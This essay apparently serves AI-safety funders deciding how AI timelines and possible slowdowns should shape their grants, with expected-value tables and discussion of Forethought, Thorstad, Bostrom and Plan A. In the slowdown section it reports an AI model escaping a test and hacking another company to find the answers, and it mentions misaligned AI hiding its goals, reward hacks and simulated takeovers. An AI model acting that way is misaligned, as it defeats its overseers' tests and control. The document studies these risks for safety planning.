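Forethought thinks the best opportunities for preventing takeover are in scenarios two to ten years away. The early end of that range suits experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once. If AI comes soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and Forethought thinks they could plausibly reduce the risk enough to pass the 30 to 50% threshold. When the note appeared in January 2026, the 2027 scenario left almost two years to work. It now leaves about one, so the advice applies best to people who already have a project under way.

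Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035. Projects that have to hire and train people cannot usefully spend tens of billions of dollars within two years. A later date gives funders time to increase their spending gradually, and probably more time to pay for research by AI systems that people still control.

The recommended scenario for people working on trajectory impact is 2045, which has the lowest K on both Mia's and Will's estimates. K doesn't affect trajectory impact, which depends on P and on how much people can improve the future. Forethought expects P to rise with time because more people will have worked on safety, and because slower progress would help methods that use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. The main counterargument is that today's models gain a detailed understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not.

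This recommendation is weaker than the one about takeover, because Forethought can't say whether improving the future gets easier or harder with time. Later actors will understand the problems better and may have more resources. But many people in AI safety now have influence because they work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, and they would lose much of it if governments or Chinese companies took the lead. P cannot exceed 1, so if it is already 70% in the 2027 scenario, it can favour 2045 by a factor of at most 1.4, which a modest loss of influence would cancel. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, Ord's essay for Forethought, also doubted that this work has more leverage if AI comes late, but was very uncertain.

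All this advice concerns leverage alone, so an actor still has to weight it by the probability of each scenario.

### What if the danger never ends?

Forethought's estimate of K covers dangers over roughly the next century. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad examines what happens if the danger continues after that. He uses a model that Ord proposed for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r.

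Suppose each century has value v if humanity survives it, and the risk that humanity doesn't is r. Surviving this century yields v, plus a 1 − r chance of surviving the next century, a (1 − r)² chance of surviving the one after that as well, and so on. The total expected value is v/r. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this one is worth five centuries of human life. If the risk is 0.2%, it is worth 500. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth 0.005v in the first case and 0.5v in the second.

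In this model, a high level of existential risk is no reason to work on reducing it, although people who think the risk is high usually take it as one. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% removes ten percentage points worth 0.05v each, and cutting it from 2% to 1% removes one point worth 0.5v, so both are worth half a century of human life. That is too little to support the claim Thorstad was arguing against, that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than work on problems such as poverty.

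The result partly depends on the assumption that later centuries are no better than this one. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, relaxes this assumption. At a risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v if the value of a century stays constant. It is worth 0.5v if that value grows in proportion to time, 4.5v if it grows with the square of time and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction. Faster growth makes the reduction worth more at every level of risk, but the increase is larger when risk is low. With growth by the square, the same reduction is worth about 50,000v if the risk per century is 0.2% rather than 20%.

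Thorstad's argument lowers K. An alignment grant may reduce the probability of takeover by as much as before, but the future it protects is shorter. Most trajectory work would lose value too, because any improvement would last only as long as humanity does. An exception is work that makes later centuries safer. If the risk is 20% per century and each century has the same value v, removing a tenth of the risk in every century is worth 0.56v, more than five times as much as doing so in this century alone.

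The argument may make no difference to someone choosing between dates. Forethought's calculation would account for continuing risk in its fifth factor, which it sets to 1. If the true value is a tenth at all three dates, every K falls by nine-tenths and the thresholds stay the same. The argument would then weaken the case for funding alignment over work that helps people now. It would affect the choice of date only if the time of AI's arrival changed the level of risk in later centuries.

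### What if the danger passes?

The main reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall sharply and permanently. Thorstad agrees that reducing risk would then be highly valuable again, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table below gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

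| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(The text of both versions of the paper gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.) The values fall from left to right because humanity has to survive the rest of the dangerous period before it benefits. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

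*Duration of the time of perils*, by Pablo, lists several reasons Carl Shulman has given to expect a short dangerous period. For example, cheap detection and sterilisation could protect people against pandemics, aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and AI systems could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. A comment under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's paper, makes the same case and adds that certainty is unnecessary, because a 50% chance of reaching such a stable state would give half the value of being sure to reach it.

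In his 2022 paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the later version he found the arguments for it inconclusive. In both, he considers whether growing wisdom, economic growth or space settlement would end the danger. Settling other planets would mainly protect people against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, and Ord puts natural risk at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself will end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

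That argument is the most relevant to alignment. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out that people don't face the creation of superintelligent AI afresh every century. They either survive the transition or don't, and if they do, a benign superintelligence might remove other risks. If the dangerous period lasts only one century and the later risk is 0.1%, the same action is worth 20v under Thorstad's formula. The usual intuition also holds again, because removing a tenth of the risk is then worth twice as much if the risk is twice as high. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk.

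Another reply in the forum discussion is that survival is evidence of safety. A civilisation that has survived 79 centuries probably didn't face a 10% risk in each of them, so its risk in the 80th is probably lower too. This raises the expected value of the future, but another commenter pointed out an error people can make when using it to value risk reduction. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v in either case, and therefore 0.1v overall. Averaging the reduction in risk (about one percentage point) and the value of surviving (about 500v) separately, then multiplying them, gives about 5v. This is fifty times too much, because most of the average reduction comes from the 20% case while most of the average value comes from the 0.1% case. The same mistake is possible with takeover impact,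 so a funder should multiply the reduction in risk by K within each scenario before averaging across scenarios.

The expected payoff depends on how likely the time of perils hypothesis is. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. In the most favourable case in the table, worth 160v, a 1% chance contributes 1.6v, sixteen times what the action is worth if the danger never ends. A chance of one in 100,000 contributes only 0.0016v. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answered that the strong version of the hypothesis combines several bold claims: that risk is very high now, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad added that it isn't obvious the combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%. Yetter-Chappell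 replied that the 1% was only an illustration, and that finding the arguments inconclusive is not enough to dismiss the hypothesis.

Alignment funders can ask the narrower question of how likely successfully aligned AI is to keep later centuries safe. Forethought's figures for K imply that it is certain to, because those figures use a fifth factor of 1 and assume that nothing goes wrong after the first century.

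## How does a possible slowdown enter the calculation?

Transformative AI might arrive in 2040 because it was hard to build, or because governments held back systems that companies could have built in 2030. A funder who sorts futures only by date would put both in the same scenario. They need separate scenarios because a slowdown moves the deadline and also changes who works on safety, which AI systems those people can use and what the rules allow.

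### What a slowdown changes

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed picture of a long slowdown. It describes "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, so a funder can use it to help estimate payoffs but not the probability of a slowdown.

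Under Plan A, companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models, as Kokotajlo explained that month in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scientists outside the companies could then study methods that are secret today. The plan would pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and vast numbers of these systems would work on alignment in guarded data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions tens of billions of researcher-years. If AI arrived in 2040 only because it was hard to build, researchers in 2035 would probably have much weaker systems to help them.

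The plan also uses different kinds of safety research at different stages. Researchers first need ways to monitor and contain AI systems they don't fully trust. They then use interpretability and better training to make expert-level AI honest. Those systems do the research for the last stage, which ideally produces a kind of AI that people can prove is safe.

Even a successful deal would probably delay dangerous AI by a decade or two at most. Arms treaties can collapse, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which the AI Futures Project thinks could be used to train a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. A theory programme that needs forty years therefore gains little from such a slowdown.

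If the deal collapsed, the new deadline could come very quickly. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and the world might have ten or a hundred times as much by then. Plan A tries to prevent this by making new data centres easy to destroy.

Badly designed rules could waste the time gained by a slowdown. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that begin with the two countries interested in a deal. In a recent one, the players kept cutting the computing power available for AI without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the systems couldn't do alignment research, so there was little progress in several years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalled similar outcomes roughly twice. The results of such games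 mostly reflect the players' beliefs, but they show why a funder can't assume that every agenda does well in a slowdown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Under rules like that, the value of a safety project would depend partly on whether it needed to train large models.

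### Three agendas in four scenarios

Suppose a funder is choosing between oversight of current models, interpretability and foundational theory. "Early" means companies could build transformative AI within about three years if nobody stopped them. The probabilities and payoffs below are invented, and the payoffs are again in hundredths of a percentage point of takeover risk.

| Scenario | Probability | Oversight | Interpretability | Theory |
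|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI, no slowdown | 0.35 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Early AI, delayed by a slowdown | 0.10 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| AI in about ten years | 0.35 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| AI in twenty years or more | 0.20 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| **Expected value** | | **5.9** | **5.75** | **5.7** |

For oversight, the sum is 0.35 × 10 + 0.10 × 8 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.20 × 1 = 5.9. Oversight keeps most of its value in a slowdown because people would still be using systems like today's. Theory's invented payoff is twice as high in a slowdown as in a world where AI simply takes ten years. This assumes that more capable AI and open research would help people turn theory into working systems.

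Now suppose the funder decides that a slowdown is more likely. The probability of early AI without a slowdown falls from the table's 0.35 to 0.25, and the probability of early AI with a slowdown rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Nothing else changes, including the technical forecast of a 45% chance that companies could build AI early.

| | Oversight | Interpretability | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown scenario at 0.10 | 5.9 | 5.75 | 5.7 |
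| Slowdown scenario at 0.20 | 5.7 | 6.35 | 6.9 |

Oversight and theory research swap places in the ranking if enough probability moves from early AI without a slowdown to early AI with one. The expected value of oversight falls only slightly, because oversight is worth almost as much with a slowdown as without one. The expected value of theory rises by 12 points per unit of probability moved, because theory achieves nothing if AI arrives early and nobody delays it.

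The break-even probability is the one at which two agendas have the same expected value. Call the probability of the slowdown scenario q. Early AI without a slowdown then has probability 0.45 − q, and the two later scenarios stay as they are. They contribute 1.6 to the value of oversight and 4.5 to the value of theory, so:

**Oversight = 10 × (0.45 − q) + 8q + 1.6 = 6.1 − 2q**

**Theory = 0 × (0.45 − q) + 12q + 4.5 = 4.5 + 12q**

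Theory and oversight are equal when 14q = 1.6, which makes q about 11.4%, only 1.4 percentage points above the funder's original estimate. As a conditional probability, that original estimate was a 22% chance that someone would delay AI that could otherwise come early. Theory becomes better than oversight when that chance is just over 25%.

Interpretability is worth 5.15 + 6q. It is never the best of the three, but at the break-even point it is within 0.04 of the other two. That makes it attractive to a funder who mainly wants to avoid a bad mistake or who can split the money.

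Theory's payoff of 12 in a slowdown may also be too high. If AI systems do billions of researcher-years of alignment work, a human theory grant adds almost nothing under Cotton-Barratt's rule that one more unit is worth 1/r. Early theory might still be valuable if it helped people choose those systems' tasks or detect faked results. If the payoff were 6 rather than 12, theory would overtake oversight only at q = 20%, and interpretability would be worth more than theory throughout.

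### Counting the slowdown twice

Before choosing q, the funder needs to check what the timeline forecast assumes about slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's forecasts exclude them, so they correspond to the 45% in the example. A funder who used that figure for early AI and ignored slowdowns would value oversight at 6.1 and theory at 4.5.

Other forecasts already include delays. A Metaculus question about when general AI will arrive covers delay for any reason, including regulation. In a forecast that depends on how fast people adopt AI, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* attributes much of the probability of a gap longer than three years to regulation alone.

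In the example, a forecast of this kind would put early AI at 35%, because the 10% chance of a slowdown is already included in the probability of later dates. If the funder doesn't realise this and applies the 22% chance of a slowdown to the 35%, another 7.8 percentage points move into the slowdown scenario. Theory then appears to be worth 6.6 and oversight 5.7, so the mistake changes the decision.

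### Separating the slowdown from the timeline

Another error is to estimate one probability of a slowdown and apply it to every timeline. In the example, a slowdown has a 10% chance overall, all of it in worlds where AI could come early. If the funder gave each timeline a 10% chance of a slowdown, the early slowdown scenario would have only a 4.5% chance. Assuming that a slowdown doesn't change payoffs in the later worlds, oversight would be worth 6.0 and theory 5.0, a gap about five times too large.

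Faster AI progress could raise or lower the probability of a slowdown. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will for restraint might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Rapid progress could therefore make governments act, but it could also leave them too little time. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres under Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Governments could start sooner by switching the chips off and sending people to check, but this would be expensive because the chips would stop serving customers. Kokotajlo also worries that a company could make a breakthrough during the negotiations. A slowdown may therefore be least likely if AI is one year away, and more likely if it is three years away and already causing visible trouble.

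The funder needs a conditional forecast, meaning the chance of a slowdown if companies could otherwise build AI by a particular date. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. There is no established source for this forecast yet.

### Research that changes the odds

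The usual formula takes the probabilities as given. Some research changes them, for example by producing evidence of danger or by making an agreement easier to enforce. Let Δq be the increase in the probability of a slowdown that a grant causes. The formula then needs an extra term:

**V(a) = Σₛ p(s) × payoff(a, s) + Δq(a) × (takeover risk without a slowdown − takeover risk with one)**

This term can be large even when Δq is tiny. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, and thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI in the current race. If the risk is 50% without a slowdown and 15% with one, a slowdown cuts it by 35 percentage points. A grant that raises the probability of a slowdown by 0.0001 therefore reduces the risk by 0.0035 percentage points, or 0.35 in the units of the table, which is more than the original gap of 0.2 between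 oversight and theory. If a slowdown cut the risk by only 10 points, the term would be 0.1.

Some evidence suggests that research can have this effect. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter calling for tools to pace AI development deliberately. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, when it endorsed the letter. That doesn't prove the research changed anyone's mind, since companies often cite work that supports what they already wanted to do. Engineering can contribute more directly. Kokotajlo wants people to build devices that verify what a data centre is doing, and estimates that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion.

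The extra term can also be negative. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists ways in which pushing for a pause could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one they needed. People who warned of a catastrophe could lose credibility if their warnings were ignored and no catastrophe followed. Work could also move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. A funder should therefore estimate how a grant affects the chance of a useful slowdown, which may differ from its effect on the chance of any slowdown.

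### Which delays count?

Anthropic provided a real test case in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected a general pause but called for a slower pace. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that the company had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

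Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its other research. In the example, this delay belongs under early AI without a slowdown.

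The announcement could still change the payoffs in that scenario. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. Their work will affect how much one more grant can add, even if the deadline hardly changes.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly better model, during which it couldn't use that model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effects of such waits, and Lifland has estimated them too.

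| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock and the others from Lifland. Both used the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume, generously, that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but these waits would add much less time than that.

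A funder could therefore sort slowdowns by how much time they give researchers. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) does this by level of political will. Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work, determined action by the US government allows one to three years, and a leading company that uses up its lead has two to nine months. With less support, a small team inside a company has to do what it can with limited computing power. The two-year monitoring project from the start of this reference might finish under US government action, but a ten-year theory programme needs international cooperation.

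Domestic regulation falls between these cases. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good for the United States to regulate its own companies before seeking a deal. Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months, which limits how long the country can wait if it insists on staying ahead. It could wait longer if Chinese developers depend on American progress, as Kokotajlo believes, because slowing American companies would then slow Chinese ones too.

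### Published probabilities

Very few people have published a probability for a slowdown, and the available numbers measure different things. According to 80,000 Hours, *AI 2040* gives a 5 to 20% chance to Plan A "or something like it". That range is for a long, verified international deal and excludes shorter delays.

Kokotajlo revised his odds for individual policies after an OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. The host of an August Lawfare podcast read out the new figures. Plan A had risen from 15% to 18%, and Plan D, in which the United States races ahead as fast as possible, had fallen from 30% to 20%. The other policies in the scenario are Plan C, which slows development by a few months while keeping the lead over China; Plan B, which also tries to hold China back; and Plan S, which shuts development down.

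If these five policies covered every possibility, the chance of some slowdown would be 80%. Kokotajlo says they don't, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as a slowdown. Someone estimating whether a ten-year theory programme would have time to finish could start with the 18% and perhaps add something for Plan S. The 80% would be far too high, because it includes delays of a few months.

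The published range of 5 to 20%, used as values of q in the invented example, spans the break-even point of 11.4%. Oversight is worth more at 5% (6.0, against 5.1 for theory), while theory is worth more at 20% (6.9, against 5.7 for oversight). Even a funder who accepts every payoff in the table therefore can't choose between them using the published range alone. The funder would also have to work out how much of the probability belongs to worlds where AI could come early.

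### How long is a delay worth?

Whether a slowdown helps depends on what researchers achieve during it. Bostrom's paper models this from a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Delay has a large downside on this view, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them.

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence is launched successfully, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, which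 is more than 40.

Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can reduce the risk. Let P be the current probability that a launch kills everyone, and suppose research reduces it continuously at a rate k. A short wait makes the launch safer at a rate of k × P. Meanwhile people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of a very long life. In this simple version of the model, the best time to launch is when:

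**k × P = (1/40) × (1 − P) − 1/1,400**

The last term accounts for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait. If the risk starts at 50%, the equation gives the following delays.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% |
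| 1% | none | 50% |

The best delay is longest when research progresses at an intermediate-to-slow rate. If research is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, so there is no reason to keep waiting. If it is very slow, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer. Bostrom finds the same pattern, except that if the initial risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

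Bostrom's delays can't be used directly in a calculation of takeover impact, because that calculation counts the whole future after takeover is avoided. Including future generations makes the deaths of people alive today a much smaller part of the total, and Bostrom cites his earlier work showing that very long delays can then be worthwhile. A funder who used Bostrom's figures to value a slowdown and Forethought's to value the future would be mixing a moral standard that counts only people alive today with one that also counts future generations.

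Research speed matters on either standard, and Bostrom doesn't expect it to stay constant. Before the decisive AI system exists, researchers can only study its predecessors. Once it exists, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower work, and then very slow fundamental research. In many versions of this model, the best pause comes after the system exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. Such a pause suits oversight and interpretability, because researchers can test their methods on the system itself. Foundational theory would contribute mainly through work done before the pause.

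Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be nowhere near enough, and even a year probably wouldn't be. A capable misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so researchers couldn't rely on tests to reveal their mistakes. They might also have to pause several times on the way to superintelligence. Lifland likewise thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If Bostrom is right about the burst of progress, much of theory's payoff of 12 in the slowdown scenario should move to oversight and interpretability. If the worst failures stay hidden, a short pause achieves much less, and the case for theory depends on the chance of a long pause.

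## Do the models favour short or long timelines?

In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord also argued that people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. In a forum reply, Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway. Their forecasts differ, but much of their disagreement is about payoffs.

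Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists considerations on each side. The table groups the main ones, and Greenblatt's point about transfer, by the term of the formula they change.

| Argument | Term | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| We can guess who will build early AI, and how | Payoff if AI comes early | Short |
| Fewer people will have worked on the problem | Marginal value if AI comes early | Short |
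| Work for early AI still helps if AI comes late | Late payoff of short-timeline work | Short |
| People can switch to long-timeline work later | Late payoff of work that starts later | Short |
| Some work consists of steps that must follow one another | Late payoff of work that starts later | Long |
| Fields, organisations and careers grow by compounding | Late payoff of work that starts now | Long |
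| The present US government is unlikely to listen | Payoff of policy work if AI comes early | Long |

Delaney finds the case for short timelines a little stronger and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which is about 2033 in Ord's forecast. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic and thinks people at AI companies should plan for earlier dates and high-school students for later ones.

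### What a five-year project loses

Ord used to think there was no time to write another book about existential risk, but now thinks that a one-in-five chance of being too late still leaves the book with 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. That figure assumes the book achieves its full value in every remaining scenario. But a book that starts to influence people in year five may need several more years to do most of its good. Ord's median date for AI's arrival is 2038, which leaves a 30% chance that AI arrives after the book starts to have influence but within about twelve years. If the book achieves only half its potential in those scenarios, its expected value is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5, or 65% of its value with no deadline.

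The funder also has to compare the book with the direct work its author could do today. Ord multiplies the value of that work because the field is neglected now. If the multiplier is 2, the book has to be 2.5 times as good as the direct work on the naive estimate, or about 3 times as good if it keeps only 65% of its value. (Neglect should be counted only once, either as a bonus for work today or as a discount on later work.) Ord thinks some projects pass such a test, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He guesses that if the best option needs five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

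Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If that milestone is the deadline, a five-year project keeps at most half its value. With the same multiplier of 2, it has to be four times as good as direct work. These estimates predate METR's November report on Anthropic.

### A degree that wins until leverage enters

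A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier works through a similar choice, but uses Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, rather than a single deadline. Some of those decisions will come before the most capable systems exist and some well afterwards.

Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036.

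| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the leverage column, the student gives up 15 points of work before 2029 and gains 18 (40% of the next 45), so the degree is the better choice. With the column, the student gives up 44 points and gains about 17.

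The leverage figures come from median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the post says they may be totally wrong. But the degree would still be the worse choice with a multiplier below 3, as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. If the degree's benefit never ended and leverage didn't drop after 2036, that threshold would be about 2.3.

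A degree is also fairly flexible, since it is useful in many scenarios. According to the post, research aimed at late AI has the further disadvantage that researchers have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

### How well does the work transfer?

Greenblatt expects work aimed at early AI to transfer pretty well if AI comes late, and expects less transfer in the other direction. The invented example at the start of this reference assumed very little transfer in either direction. Work on current models had a payoff of 4 if AI came early and 1 if it came late, and theory had payoffs of 0 and 6. With those payoffs, work on current models was the better choice if the chance of early AI was above 56%.

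Let E be the early payoff of the short-timeline work and L the late payoff of the long-timeline work. The short-timeline work achieves a share s of L if AI comes late, and the long-timeline work achieves a share t of E if AI comes early. The two are equally good when:

**odds of early AI = (L / E) × (1 − s) / (1 − t)**

In the example, s is one-sixth and t is zero. If s were one-half, work on current models would be worth 3 if AI came late, and the break-even probability would fall from 56% to 43%. Good transfer can therefore justify short-timeline work even for someone who thinks AI will probably come late.

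Greenblatt's view of transfer is an impression from practice, and s could even be negative. One reader objected that AI companies have used the possibility of early AI to justify pushing the technology forward, which does harm if there was more time. Ord's essay suggests less dramatic harms. People who expect AI soon may compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the leading companies or the government, or give warnings that discredit them if years pass without a transformation. These harms apply mostly to advocacy and work inside companies. A monitoring method that becomes obsolete has a late payoff near zero but is unlikely to leave anyone worse off.

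### Can long-timeline work wait?

A reader of Delaney's post concluded from the asymmetry that researchers should do the work for short timelines now, because it can't wait, and the work for long timelines later, if there is still time. Foundational theory is a difficult case for this rule because it takes ten years of steps that have to happen in order.

Suppose the funder pays for the two-year monitoring project first and starts the theory programme in 2028 instead of 2026. The programme then finishes in 2038 instead of 2036, and the delay loses the funder its payoff only if AI arrives between those dates. Ord gives a 50% chance that AI arrives after 2038, and interpolating between his published figures gives about 59% for after 2036. The delay lowers the chance that the programme finishes before AI arrives by about nine percentage points, which reduces its expected value by 15%.

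That is a small loss for two years of other work, because Ord's forecast is so spread out, and the rule therefore holds up better than one might expect. Delay would matter much more with a known deadline. If governments held superintelligence back until 2040, as in Plan A, a programme that began in 2026 would leave four years to turn its results into working systems, and one that began in 2031 would finish too late.

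It is harder to know when to stop waiting. If AI had not arrived by 2028, less than a tenth of Ord's distribution would have been ruled out, and the chance that AI was still more than ten years away would be at most 56%, slightly lower than in 2026. A funder who waited in 2026 would have much the same reason to wait again, and the programme might never start. Delaney argues that it is easier to switch from short-timeline to long-timeline plans than the reverse, because a long timeline leaves time to change plans. But the option to switch is of little use if the funder can't tell when to switch, and Ord doubts that the uncertainty will be resolved until events are upon us.

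Delay matters more when work compounds. If an organisation grows at 21% a year, the recent rate for technical AI safety staff, starting two years late leaves it about a third smaller at every later date. Ord gives two examples of compounding work. He and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage donations, and more than 10,000 people have joined. AI governance grew from an idea into a field with hundreds of practitioners in about ten years. Ord picked both successes with hindsight, and the typical new organisation presumably grows far less. Delaney leans towards short timelines but also makes an exception for community building, because nobody can rush it at the end.

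### Could AI finish the sequence?

All of this assumes that the ten-year programme takes the full ten years. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that people could hand a half-developed theory to AI systems as soon as those systems can continue the research. The systems could use the theory to decide what to work on. Without it, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement.

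A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines still reduce the usefulness of such research, probably by a factor of ten. Theory takes time away from monitoring and policy, and a mistaken theory could entrench bad ideas in AI systems that inherit it. Even by that estimate, theory has some value if AI comes early. Setting its early payoff in the example to a tenth of its late payoff, or 0.6 instead of 0, raises the break-even probability from 56% to 60%.

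By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company's system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

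In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best of these methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The humans had one attempt, whereas the agents could keep improving their scores on a benchmark. The experimenters chose these failures partly because public benchmarks exist for them, which isn't true of problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal.

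Theory has few benchmarks of that kind. AI can now prove hard theorems that people have stated precisely, but a theory of what it means for a machine to have a goal also needs someone to decide which definitions are worth having. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in directing research agents, especially in coming up with ideas, though it tested this only on creating benchmarks. The agents were also not good enough at finding reward hacks, where a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

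Suppose six of the ten years go on proofs, code and experiments, and the other four on choosing questions and judging answers. If AI makes the first part three times as fast, the programme takes 6/3 + 4, or six years. Speeding up only the first part can never bring the total below four years. Tripling the output may also not triple the speed, because some steps can't start until earlier ones finish, however many agents work in parallel.

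Faster research would make theory more attractive and reduce the loss from waiting. If the faster tools arrive in 2028 and help equally at every stage, a programme that starts then finishes in 2034, only about fourteen months after one that started in 2026. On Ord's forecast, the chance that AI arrives after the later programme has finished rises from 50% to about 67%. The 67% figure is too high if the tools arrive sooner than Ord expects, since they would also speed up AI development and make AI arrive earlier.

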